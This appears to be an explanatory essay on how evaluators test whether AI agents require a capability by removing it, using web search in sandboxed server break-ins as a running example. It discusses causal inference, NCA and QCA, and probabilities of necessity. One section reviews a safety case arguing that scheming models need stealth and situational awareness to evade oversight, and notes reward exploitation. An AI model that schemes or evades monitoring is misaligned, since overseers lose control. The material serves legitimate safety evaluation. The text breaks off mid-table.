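# Testing whether AI agents require a capability by taking it away

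## What it means to say that an agent requires a capability

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone work with pathogens. When a system passes such a test, they often want to know what the success depended on. One method is to take away a tool, the internet connection or a piece of knowledge, rerun the test and measure how often the system still succeeds. Another is to infer the answer from records of past runs.

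Suppose a system breaks into a test server, and the record of the run shows that it found a description of the server's flaw through a web search. The system required web search only if it would have failed without it. In that case, cutting off search protects against this system, at least for this kind of attack. Otherwise, cutting off search gives a developer very little protection. The record doesn't show whether the system required search, because once it had found the description, it had no reason to try anything else.

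### Agents, tasks and attempts

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in steps and use tools. Everything in the agent apart from the model is called the scaffold, or harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes the prompts, tools and control logic in the scaffold, and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also includes memory. The control logic is typically a loop in which the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command.

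Whether the scaffold belongs to the thing under test is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define a language model as only the mathematical function that training produced, and treat prompts and other scaffolding as background conditions of the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts the scaffold, or harness, as part of what an evaluation tests, since a restrictive harness can lower a capable model's score. The broader definition is more useful for removal experiments, because tools are part of the scaffold and the function alone has no tools to remove.

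Evaluators cannot let an agent attack a real hospital, so they use hazardous tasks, which are tests that stand in for real harm. For example, an agent might have to exploit a vulnerable program in a sandbox (an isolated computer) or answer biology questions whose answers could be used for medicine or weapons. Findings from these tasks apply to real situations only to the extent that the two are similar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that the significance of dangerous-capability tests depends on whether the tested abilities transfer to real environments, tools and permissions.

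The same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore often report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. Chen and colleagues introduced the usual way of estimating it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, counts the c successes and computes

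$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then averages over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works the case of 50 successes in 200 attempts, where pass@1 is about 0.25 and pass@10 about 0.94. The estimate assumes that the attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and an agent whose memory carries over from one attempt to the next breaks that assumption.

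### What an evaluator can withhold

A tool is something the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a search function, a debugger or a command line. Internet access is the connection that some of those tools use. The two are easy to confuse when the tool is web search. An agent that loses its search function can still download pages if it keeps a command line with a live connection. The command line is a substitute if the evaluator meant to withhold only the search function. If the evaluator meant to withhold the internet, the command line is a leak, because the agent still has the access that was supposed to be removed.

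*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, uses the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that surround a system, such as internet access. A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to get others. The paper's example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, so it can navigate to a calculator page and add them there. Removing a calculator tool from such an agent would do little to stop it from adding the numbers.

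An agent's knowledge can be in the prompt, which is the text that the scaffold or the user gives the model, or in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no offensive cyber ability of its own that may gain one when its system prompt contains the documentation for attack software. Deleting that documentation is quick and does not change the model, but the agent may still have the knowledge, since the model may have seen the same documentation in training. Removing knowledge from the weights requires changing the training data or altering the trained model, and either step can cause collateral loss, which is damage to abilities that the evaluator wanted to keep.

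### Required, helpful and sufficient

A removal experiment compares runs in which the agent has the capability under study (the full-access condition) with runs in which it does not (the withheld condition). Everything else is meant to stay the same. The success rate in the withheld condition is called the residual success.

A capability is helpful if an agent succeeds more often with it than without it. An agent requires a capability if it succeeds with the capability and fails without it. A capability is sufficient if having it is enough for success. In the server break-in, a network connection to the server is required but not sufficient. A debugger may double the agent's success rate, which makes it helpful, but it is not required because the agent sometimes gets in without one. A finished attack program in the prompt may be nearly sufficient for an agent that can run it, but an agent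 that can write its own program does not require it.

If an agent fails a task both with and without a capability, the test doesn't show whether the agent requires that capability. The agent's residual success is zero whichever capability the evaluator removes, so a careless reader could wrongly conclude that it requires all of them.

The phrase "does not succeed" is also imprecise. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working attack program, but nobody would say it is able to write one. So requiring a capability cannot mean that success without it is strictly impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for tasks under a fixed computing budget, one so close to zero that success counts as a statistical impossibility and a higher one that marks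 reliable solving. A residual success rate of 3% could easily fall between them, meaning that the agent is no longer reliable but still succeeds occasionally. For most purposes that would count as failure. For a hazardous task it may not, and Harding and Sharadin allow that with some harmful abilities, a single kind of situation in which the model succeeds is already cause for concern. The evaluator has to consider the harm when choosing the threshold, and should state the threshold chosen.

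### The full form of a requirement claim

A complete claim that an agent requires a capability has the form "agent A requires capability C for task set T, in environment E, within budget B." The budget covers attempts, time, computing power and any other resource the evaluator limits. "Hacking requires web search" is too incomplete to be true or false because it leaves out the agent, the environment and the budget, and doesn't specify which hacking tasks it covers.

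Suppose an agent has ten attempts to break into a server running an old program with a publicly documented flaw. It succeeds with web search but fails all ten times without it, so on this evidence it requires web search.

- Replace the agent's model with one that learned about the flaw in training. The new agent does not require search.
- Replace the task with a server whose flaw is visible in its own source code, which the agent can read. Search is no longer required.
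- Keep the task but put a copy of the program's security notices on the sandbox's disk, and the changed environment makes search dispensable.
- Raise the budget from ten attempts to a thousand, and the agent may find the flaw by trial and error.

Whether an agent requires a capability can depend heavily on the budget of attempts. If an agent without search succeeds on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a single attempt will almost always fail, but a hundred attempts will include at least one success about 87% of the time. An evaluator who allows one attempt and an attacker who can make a hundred would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent requires search.

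Whether an agent requires a capability depends on the task set, because the tasks in a benchmark rarely all need the same capabilities. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate ordinary computer programs, includes an audit of 369 tasks from OSWorld, an existing collection. Three reviewers separately judged whether each task makes the agent use a live public website or service. They agreed that 295 tasks do not and should be kept, and that 67 should be excluded, but they disagreed on seven. So there is no single answer to whether OSWorld requires the internet. The reviewers inspected the tasks but did not test a disconnected agent, which may be able to complete a task without a website that a human reader thinks it needs.

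Failure in the withheld condition may reflect how the evaluator set up the agent. Harding and Sharadin borrow the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. Someone who can tell a genuine Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability in a badly lit room, though he may misjudge vases there. Elicitation is the work evaluators do on prompts, scaffold and training to bring out an agent's best performance. An agent whose prompt tells it to look everything up may fail without search, and a better prompt might be enough to fix this.

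The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, saw the same relativity in causal claims generally. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now when he had not developed it before, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Mackie calls the background within which one looks for a difference the causal field, and says that a feature can be part of the field or a possible cause, but not both at once. The evaluator's description of agent A must therefore leave open whether A has capability C. If having web search is part of what makes it this agent, then taking search away produces a different agent, and the question of whether the original agent requires search has no answer.

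### Two routes to the same fact

Suppose the break-in depends on one fact, such as the default password of a particular device. The agent can find the password by searching the web, or the model can recall it from training. Both routes are reliable, and the agent has everything else it needs.

| Web search | Password in the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| available | available | success |
| withheld | available | success |
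| available | withheld | success |
| withheld | withheld | failure |

An evaluator who withholds only search finds no change and rightly concludes that the agent does not require search. The same is true of withholding only the memory. But these two findings don't show that the agent can do without both, because it requires one or the other. A developer who wants to stop this attack by controlling the password has to block both routes to it, which no experiment that removes one thing at a time could have revealed.

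The number of conditions grows quickly when testing combinations of capabilities. Two capabilities make four conditions, and each further capability doubles the number. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five components of a scaffold, each of which can be on or off, so a complete comparison takes 32 configurations. Results are also harder to interpret because different ways of completing a task are seldom equally reliable. If the model recalls the password only half the time, withholding search will lower the success rate. This correctly indicates that search helps, but it doesn't reveal that the model can sometimes succeed by recall instead.

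Mackie's account of causes fits this case closely. When experts say that a short-circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", which Mackie shortens to an INUS condition. The short-circuit was insufficient by itself because the fire also needed something inflammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but they were unnecessary because an overturned stove could have started a fire instead. If W is web search, M is the memory and R is the rest of what the break-in takes, success occurs exactly when (W and R) or (M and R) holds. Search and the memory are each INUS conditions, while the agent requires R because it belongs to both sufficient sets. Mackie also considers two criminals who commit a crime that their boss would have sent others to commit if they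 had not. They caused the crime, although it would have happened without them. Similarly, when an agent looks up a password that its model could have recalled, the search produces the success although the agent does not require it.

### Seeing an absence and making one

The question about the break-in was counterfactual because it concerned one run that had already happened. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review, separates such questions from interventional ones, which are about what would happen if someone imposed a given action on a whole population. In its example, you guess heads on a coin toss and lose. Guessing tails is no better as a policy, but it would have won that toss. Removal experiments measure interventional effects. The probability of necessity is the chance that a particular success would have been a failure without the capability, and estimating it from experimental results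 requires further assumptions.

Records of past runs usually include some in which the agent never searched the web, and an evaluator can calculate how often those succeeded, written P(success | no search). The withheld condition of an experiment measures P(success | do(no search)), where "do" means that somebody imposed the absence. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses the same operator to define a model's capability as the probability of success once the evaluator has set the state of whatever the task depends on. The observed and experimental success rates can differ greatly. If an agent skips the search on tasks whose answers its model already holds, its runs without search will usually succeed, but they are a poor guide to how it would perform without search on the tasks where it does look things up.

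The opposite error is also possible, because a capability may appear in every successful run and in none of the failures without contributing to the success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) discusses an old example in which factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London then go home. On Sundays neither happens, so the records show the two events always present or absent together. But if someone silenced the Manchester hooters on a working day, the Londoners would still go home as usual.

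An observational necessity estimate is a judgement that an agent requires a capability, based on runs in which nobody controlled whether the capability was present or used. Such runs can sometimes be enough to work out what would happen if the capability were removed. Hitchcock (2018), in *Supplement to Causal Models*, describes the do-calculus, a set of rules that covers every case where ordinary conditional probabilities are enough to work out the result of an intervention. But to apply the rules, the evaluator must already have at least a partial model of what causes what.

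## Estimating necessity from records of past runs

Suppose an evaluator has the logs of 200 runs in which agents tried to break into test servers. Web search was available in every run, and the agents chose whether to use it. They searched in 120 runs and succeeded in 60 of them. They succeeded in 4 of the 80 runs in which they didn't search.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used search | 60 | 60 | 120 |
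| Did not use search | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

There are two obvious ways to estimate necessity from this table. One is to take the share of successful runs that used search, 60 out of 64, or 94%. The other is to compare the success rate of runs without search (5%) with that of runs with it (50%).

The first figure is weaker because it depends on how often agents search. If they had searched in 190 of the 200 runs and succeeded 30% of the time whether they searched or not, then 57 of their 60 successes (95%) would have involved search, even though it made no difference. The success rate without search doesn't have this problem, but it is still an observational estimate of necessity, since nobody controlled which runs used search.

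### Empty corners and consistency scores

Social scientists often can't experiment on the countries and companies they study, so they have developed formal methods for finding necessary conditions in records. One is Jan Dul's Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA). In a book on the method, *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2026) recalls being asked whether coffee was necessary for writing it, and answering that coffee only helped, whereas focus, time and perseverance were necessary.

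Ordinary regression estimates how much an outcome changes on average as a condition changes, so it can't show whether the condition is necessary or only helpful. Necessary condition analysis (NCA) looks for combinations of condition and outcome that never occur. The analyst plots each case with the level of the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If a high outcome requires a high level of the condition, the upper-left corner will be empty. The analyst then draws a ceiling line between the empty area and the cases. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How does NCA work?* defines the effect size as the empty area divided by the total area where cases could fall.

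For example, suppose the logs also record how many searches each run made, from 0 to 10, and what percentage of the attack it completed, from 0 to 100. No run with fewer than two searches gets past 40%, and no run with fewer than five gets past 80%. The empty area is 2 × 60 plus 3 × 20, or 180. The whole plot covers 10 × 100, or 1,000, so the effect size is 0.18. NCA would then support the statement "in kind" that searching is necessary for completing most of the attack, and the statement "in degree" that getting past 80% takes at least five searches.

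*Chapter 4 Data analysis*, from an online book on NCA, gives an effect size above 0.1 and a p-value below 0.05 as example thresholds for accepting that a condition is necessary. To get the p-value, the software shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and counts how often the shuffled data leave an empty corner at least as large as the one in the real data. As few as four cases can pass the p-value threshold, because four cases have 24 possible orderings and 1/24 is about 0.042. A low p-value means the empty corner is unlikely to be a coincidence between unrelated variables, but it doesn't show why the variables are related.

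In the 200-run table, the upper-left corner holds the successes without search. It contains four runs, so search is not necessary under a strict reading of NCA. ERIM's *NCA parameters* also allows a looser reading, in which the "empty" area counts as typically empty if it holds only a small proportion of the observations, such as 5%. Four runs are 2% of all 200, so search would count as typically necessary, although they are 6% of the successes. An evaluator who counts exceptions as a share of all runs could make search look more necessary just by adding failed runs.

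Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, treats conditions and outcomes as sets. In its fuzzy version a case can belong to a set partly. If case i belongs to the set of heavy searchers to degree x and to the set of successful attacks to degree y, the consistency of the claim that heavy searching is necessary is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

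A run with a success score of 0.8 and a search score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the numerator and 0.8 to the denominator, which lowers the consistency. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the share of successes that involved search. The 200 runs therefore have a consistency of 0.94, which is above the 0.9 that researchers usually require. The useless search tool in the 190-run example would also pass, with a consistency of 0.95. Vis and Dul recommend adding NCA to fuzzy-set QCA so that researchers can also study degree, such as what level of economic development is necessary for a high level of democracy.

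### Scoring what each task demands

Both methods need a record of whether each case had the condition. A log shows whether an agent searched, but not whether it planned or remembered something. For abilities like these, researchers can instead score how much each task requires them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, had two language models rate how much more than 19,000 test items demand each of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 (not required) to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings hardly agreed and merged the rest into eight dimensions.

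A statistical model then estimates an agent's level on each dimension from the items it passed and failed. For each dimension k that an item demands, the agent has a margin m, equal to its ability minus the item's demand. The model combines the K margins into a single score,

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

and converts the score into a probability of success, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant α sets the overall level. The parameter τ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Near zero, the formula averages the margins, so strengths and weaknesses cancel out. At high values, the weakest ability decides the result.

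In this model, whether an agent requires an ability depends heavily on τ. If an item demands two abilities and an agent has a margin of +3 on one and −3 on the other, then with α at zero, averaging gives a 50% chance of success and the weakest-ability rule gives about 5%. Prunty and colleagues use a τ of 1, which gives about 9%, because it worked best at recovering the known abilities of simulated agents. They leave it to future work to test whether real tasks behave this way. The model can therefore be useful for predicting which items an agent will pass, but it is poor evidence about requirements. This is because the ratings already contain a judgement about which abilities each item requires, and τ contains an assumption about whether other abilities can substitute for them.

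### Why the 200 runs do not establish a requirement

In logic, search is a necessary condition for success if every success involves search. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) distinguishes this from being a necessary cause. The measure for a necessary cause is the probability of necessity,

$$P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

where x′ and y′ stand for the absence of x and y. For the logs, this is the share of the 60 successful searching runs that would have failed without search. Nobody saw what those runs would have done without it, so the share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

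The logs put only wide bounds on how often the agents would have succeeded without search. If search had been unavailable in all 200 runs, the 80 runs that ignored it would presumably have gone the same way, with 4 successes. The other 120 might have produced anywhere from 0 to 120 successes, so the overall success rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 62%. If having search never turns a success into a failure, the 60 searching runs that failed would have failed anyway, and the upper limit drops to 32%, which is the agents' actual success rate. The logs are therefore compatible both with search being nearly indispensable and with search making no difference. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives formulas for estimating the probability of necessity from observational data, but, like the do-calculus, they depend on a causal model, in this case of how the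 agents came to search and succeed.

Asking the agent whether it needed the search is not a reliable alternative. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares the three features that a language model cites for a decision, such as recommending an advisor, with the effects of altering or keeping those features. The average correlation between a model's own ranking of the features and their measured importance ranged from 0.014 to 0.755, depending on the model, the type of decision and the measure, so some models' explanations were fairly informative and others were almost worthless.

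#### Agents choose when to search

Suppose one agent produced all 200 runs. In 120 runs the server ran a well-known program, and in the other 80 it ran custom software that nobody had written about. The agent searches whenever it recognises the program. It also learned a lot about well-known programs in training, so it breaks into half of those servers with or without search, but only 5% of the servers running custom software. These runs would produce the table above because the agent searches on the tasks it is already good at. Cutting off search would not change its success rate.

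The bias is reversed if the agent skips search on tasks whose answers its model has already learned, because search then looks less useful than it is. An evaluator can reduce both problems by comparing runs on the same server, if the logs contain enough runs with and without search. This doesn't remove differences that arise during a run. For instance, an agent may search only after it finds a promising error message, and that message may be the real reason its runs with search succeed more often.

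#### Stronger models search more

Logs from real use usually mix several models. Suppose the 200 runs came from two.

| | Runs with search | Successes | Runs without search | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 75 | 60 (80%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Weaker model | 45 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Both | 120 | 60 (50%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |

The stronger model succeeds 80% of the time with or without search, and the weaker one never succeeds. Search appears to matter in the combined figures only because the stronger model searches far more often. Separating the models removes the difference, but it leaves only five runs in which the stronger model didn't search, too few to estimate a success rate with confidence.

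NCA would not reveal this on its own. It examines one condition and one outcome at a time, so, as *Chapter 4 Data analysis* notes, including or excluding other variables doesn't affect its results. This makes the method simple to apply, but recording which model produced each run would not change the result for search. An empty corner can result from any cause that makes the condition and the outcome rise together. *The Bare Necessities of NCA* describes the geometric idea as attractive but calls psychology "an awkward habitat" for it. Agent logs pose a similar problem, because a stronger model tends to do more of everything that helps.

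#### A capability that is never absent

If the agents had searched in all 200 runs, every success would have involved search and the QCA consistency would have been 1. But an evaluator couldn't have learned from those runs what happens without search, because the cells for success and failure without it would both have been empty. *Chapter 3 Data*, from the same online book on NCA, describes cases like this, in which every observation meets the condition and the empty corner can't be seen until somebody reduces the condition.

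Prunty and colleagues had a version of this problem with language. All of their test items demand it, 97% of them at level 1 or 2. To test whether their model could estimate an agent's language ability at all, they created 20 simulated agents with known abilities, generated answers for them and checked how well the model recovered the abilities from the answers. When the model averaged the margins, the correlation between the true and estimated language abilities was 0.67, among the lowest of the eight dimensions. Language contributes to every item, so the answers rarely isolate its effect. With τ set to 1, the correlation rose to 0.90.

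This result is better than one might expect, and it was possible because the items demand slightly different amounts of language. But the researchers used the same assumptions to generate the answers and to analyse them, and they acknowledge that this shows only that the method works if those assumptions are true. The simulation also concerns how much language ability an agent has. The collection can't be used to test whether an agent can succeed without any language ability, because every item demands some.

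### Requirements that rest on argument

Sometimes there are no runs to count, as was the case for Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model needs two capabilities to cause severe harm in this way. These are stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows relevant facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them.

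If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one can't cause it, so DeepMind had to show only that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed its tests of one or the other. Failing either set of tests is enough only if both requirement claims are true. If a model can do severe harm without situational awareness, for example, failing the awareness tests isn't enough to show that it is safe.

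DeepMind's reasoning is sensible but limited. A model unaware that people monitor it, or of how they do so, has little basis for deciding what to hide. DeepMind also argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind couldn't have tested the claim directly, because that would have meant letting models with and without situational awareness try to cause a disaster.

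Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, with limited input from DeepMind. They found the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses and praised DeepMind for releasing its tests, but they were less satisfied with the evidence for the requirements. DeepMind had labelled its support for the situational awareness requirement "expert consensus" and cited two sources. One, a report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately but doesn't establish how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it.

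DeepMind cited further papers on what level of awareness is necessary, but two of them mainly measure situational awareness and don't establish at what level it becomes dangerous. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the sources support the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The sources don't show that "basic" awareness is the right minimum for severe harm. In NCA's terms, DeepMind claimed necessity in degree, but its sources support at most necessity in kind.

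The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the stealth requirement. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. Neither required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The two cases refute the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but because both were accidents, they don't show that a model could deliberately scheme its way to severe harm without stealth. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's headline claim covers all harm from a misaligned model, while DeepMind's argument is about scheming.

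Their objection about substitutes is harder to answer. A model may not need to work out its situation if somebody tells it. An employee might paste internal security documents into the prompt, or give the agent a privileged account it would otherwise have had to find. *Chapter 2 Theory*, also from the online book on NCA, says anyone who claims a condition is necessary should explain why nothing else could compensate for its absence. DeepMind's argument needs an explanation of why information from the model's surroundings couldn't compensate for an inability to work out its situation.

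The reviewers also made claims about which capabilities are required. In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher runs an agent in a sandbox and mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The reviewers list cybersecurity skill and long-horizon planning as necessary for the agent to cause harm, and situational awareness, stealth and persuasion as merely helpful. Their judgement is plausible, but nobody has tested it, so it can cast doubt on DeepMind's list but can't establish a better one.

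Expert judgement is more useful when others can see what it assumes. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose that assessors trace each path from an AI system's capabilities to harm, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, and write down the assumptions behind each estimate. They warn that a safety assessment may become invalid if its assumptions fail. In DeepMind's case, one such assumption would be that nobody gives the model the information it failed to find in the tests.

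### What records can establish

An evaluator who already has logs can calculate all the figures in this section in an afternoon, without running an agent again. Records also cover events that no evaluator could stage. For example, CrowdStrike's accidental crash of 8.5 million computers is evidence about whether causing a crash on that scale requires stealth. Logs from real use also contain tasks and combinations of tools that an evaluator might never have thought to test, so they are a good source of ideas about which capabilities to remove in an experiment.

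Records are most useful for refuting a claim that a condition is necessary. *Chapter 3 Data* points out that a single case can refute a strict claim if the outcome occurred without the condition. The researcher can select only successes and ignore the failures. For example, Fujita and Kusano (2020) proposed three conditions as necessary for a Japanese prime minister to visit the controversial Yasukuni Shrine, including a conservative ruling party and a popular government. They examined the five cases among 22 cabinets in which the prime minister visited, and found all three conditions in each. This didn't prove the theory, but a single visit without a popular government would have refuted that part of it.

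The four successes without search in the 200-run table are therefore more informative than the 60 with it. If the logs are complete, the agents did not require search in those four runs. The evaluator should check whether they could have got the same information another way, such as through a command line with a live connection or from notes left over from an earlier run. An agent that did may have required the description of the flaw without requiring search. *Chapter 2 Theory* compares confusing these two requirements to claiming that an apple pie requires green apples, when it does require apples but red ones will do.

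Four exceptions don't rule out a narrower requirement. Perhaps all four servers had flaws that were visible in their own source code, and the agents do require search for every other kind of server. The same chapter recommends using exceptions this way to work out where a claim holds. But an evaluator who narrows a claim after each exception can make almost any claim fit the logs it came from, so the narrower claim needs testing on runs that weren't used to narrow it.

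## What removing a capability can prove

From the logs of the 200 break-in runs, an evaluator can work out only that cutting off web search would leave the agents with a success rate somewhere between 2% and 62%. To narrow this down, the evaluator has to switch search off. Suppose that 200 new runs, on the same servers and with the same mix of models, produce 40 successes without search. The residual success is then 20%, which is an estimate of

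$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{do}(\text{capability absent}))$$

As before, "do" means that someone removed the capability. The 5% success rate of the 80 logged runs without search is a different quantity, because the agents in those runs chose not to search.

### Why it matters who switches search off

A causal diagram of the logs would show arrows from the type of server to both search and success, and from search to success. *Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as surgery on such a diagram, because it removes the arrows pointing to the variable being set and leaves the rest alone. Once the evaluator has switched search off, hard servers are still hard, but neither the type of server nor the strength of the model affects whether the agent searches.

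Medical trials rely on the same principle. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* uses the example of the cancer drug pembrolizumab. If doctors choose who receives it, those patients may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded. Random assignment prevents those differences from determining who receives the drug, so a trial can measure the drug's effect.

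For the break-ins, different explanations of the same logs predict very different results once search is off.

| Explanation of the logs | Expected successes in 200 runs without search |
|---|---|
| The agent searches mainly on servers that it can break into equally well without search | 64 (32%) |
| A stronger model searches more often but doesn't benefit from it | 64 (32%) |
| Every successful run that used search would have failed without it, and search made no difference to the failures | 4 (2%) |

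None of these explanations predicts the experiment's 40 successes. Removing search lowered the success rate from 32% to 20%, so search evidently helps. But the agents don't require it for this set of servers as a whole, provided no leak gave them access to it.

The evaluator can toss a coin before each run to decide whether to remove the capability, which makes the two conditions alike on average, or run every server in both conditions, which makes the mix of servers identical. Either way, the assignment must not depend on anything that also affects success. An evaluator who withheld search only from the stronger model, perhaps because it seemed more dangerous, would again be comparing strong models with weak ones. Even proper assignment can't guarantee that switching off search removed only search.

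### The probability of necessity

A developer deciding whether to cut off search mainly needs to know the residual success, which is how often the agents would still get in. Someone investigating past break-ins may instead want the probability of necessity (PN), a measure that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined. Here, PN is the share of the 60 successful runs with search that would have failed without it.

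The logs alone put no limits on this share. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that without further assumptions an experiment alone doesn't either, but that the two together do:

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{P(y)-P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}\right\} \le \text{PN} \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y'_{x'})-P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right\}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(y) | success rate in the logs, where agents chose whether to search | 64/200 = 0.32 |
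| P(x, y) | share of logged runs that used search and succeeded | 60/200 = 0.30 |
| P(x′, y′) | share of logged runs that didn't use search and failed | 76/200 = 0.38 |
| P(y) with subscript x′ | residual success, another way to write P(y \| do(x′)) | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| P(y′) with subscript x′ | failure rate with search removed | 160/200 = 0.80 |

The lower bound is (0.32 − 0.20)/0.30, or 0.40. The upper formula gives (0.80 − 0.38)/0.30, or 1.4, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the upper bound is 1.

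The reasoning behind the bounds is easier to follow with counts of runs. Of the 80 logged runs that didn't use search, 4 succeeded, and the same 4 would have succeeded if search had been unavailable. Tian and Pearl call this the consistency condition, which says that imposing a state of affairs that already held changes nothing. The experiment indicates that 40 of the 200 runs would have succeeded without search, so the other 36 must be among the 120 runs that used it. Of those 120 runs, 60 succeeded and 60 failed.

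- If all 36 are among the successes, the remaining 24 successes needed search, and PN is 24/60, or 0.40.
- If all 36 are among the failures, every one of the 60 successes needed search, and PN is 1. In that case, search also ruined 36 runs that would have succeeded without it.

#### Why the logs suggested 0.90

An evaluator with only the logs might have estimated PN as (0.50 − 0.05)/0.50, or 0.90. Epidemiologists call this the excess risk ratio and often use it to estimate what share of cases an exposure caused. Tian and Pearl show that it equals PN only under the assumptions that nothing affects both the exposure and the outcome and that the exposure never prevents the outcome.

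The estimate of 0.90 assumes that the runs that used search would have succeeded only 5% of the time without it, like the runs that didn't use it. But the experiment implies that they would have succeeded in 36 of 120 cases, or 30%. Agents that chose to search could often have managed without it, because they tended to be stronger or to face easier servers. Tian and Pearl correct for this by adding

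$$\frac{P(y \mid x') - P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)} = \frac{0.05 - 0.20}{0.30} = -0.50$$

which reduces 0.90 to 0.40 if search never does any harm. The experiment doesn't rule out a PN of 0.90, which is still within the bounds. But it does remove the reason for believing in that figure.

The correction can also go the other way. In an example with invented numbers, Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug that may have killed a patient. In the records, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose to take the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't, so the drug looks protective. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug caused only about one in eight deaths among those who took it. Yet the records and the trial together show that every patient who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. At the trial's rate of 14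 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 people in the records would have died if none had taken it, and the people who avoided the drug already account for all 28.

#### Whether search can do harm

Monotonicity is the assumption that having a capability never turns a success into a failure. If it holds, none of the 36 runs can be among the failures, and PN equals its lower bound of 0.40.

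The data can refute this assumption but can't prove it. If search never does harm, removing it can't raise the success rate above the 32% in the logs, apart from sampling error. If the agents had succeeded in 45% of the runs without search, either search was ruining some runs or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. A residual success of 20% is compatible with monotonicity, but also with search helping in many runs and doing harm in a few.

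Real tools give good reason to doubt monotonicity. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), all eleven models scored higher on a set of 1,116 questions when they had tools, but the tools also introduced new errors. Qwen3.8 Flash improved the most, from 36.6% to 45.5%. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes one way tools can cause errors, which is that a model relies too much on a tool's output and too little on its own knowledge. Similarly, an agent attacking a server might find a description of the wrong version of a program and use its whole budget trying to exploit a flaw that isn't there.

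Even a few such cases change the result. If 6 of the 60 failures would have been successes without search, then only 30 of the 60 successes would have happened without it, and PN is 0.50. An evaluator should therefore report 0.40 as a lower bound on PN, and as an estimate only with a specific reason to think search is harmless.

#### Narrowing the range

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds by using measurements of other variables, which here could include the type of server. Suppose that in both the logs and the experiment, half of the 200 servers ran well-known programs and half ran custom software.

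| | Used search, succeeded | Used search, failed | No search, succeeded | No search, failed | Successes in 100 runs with search removed |
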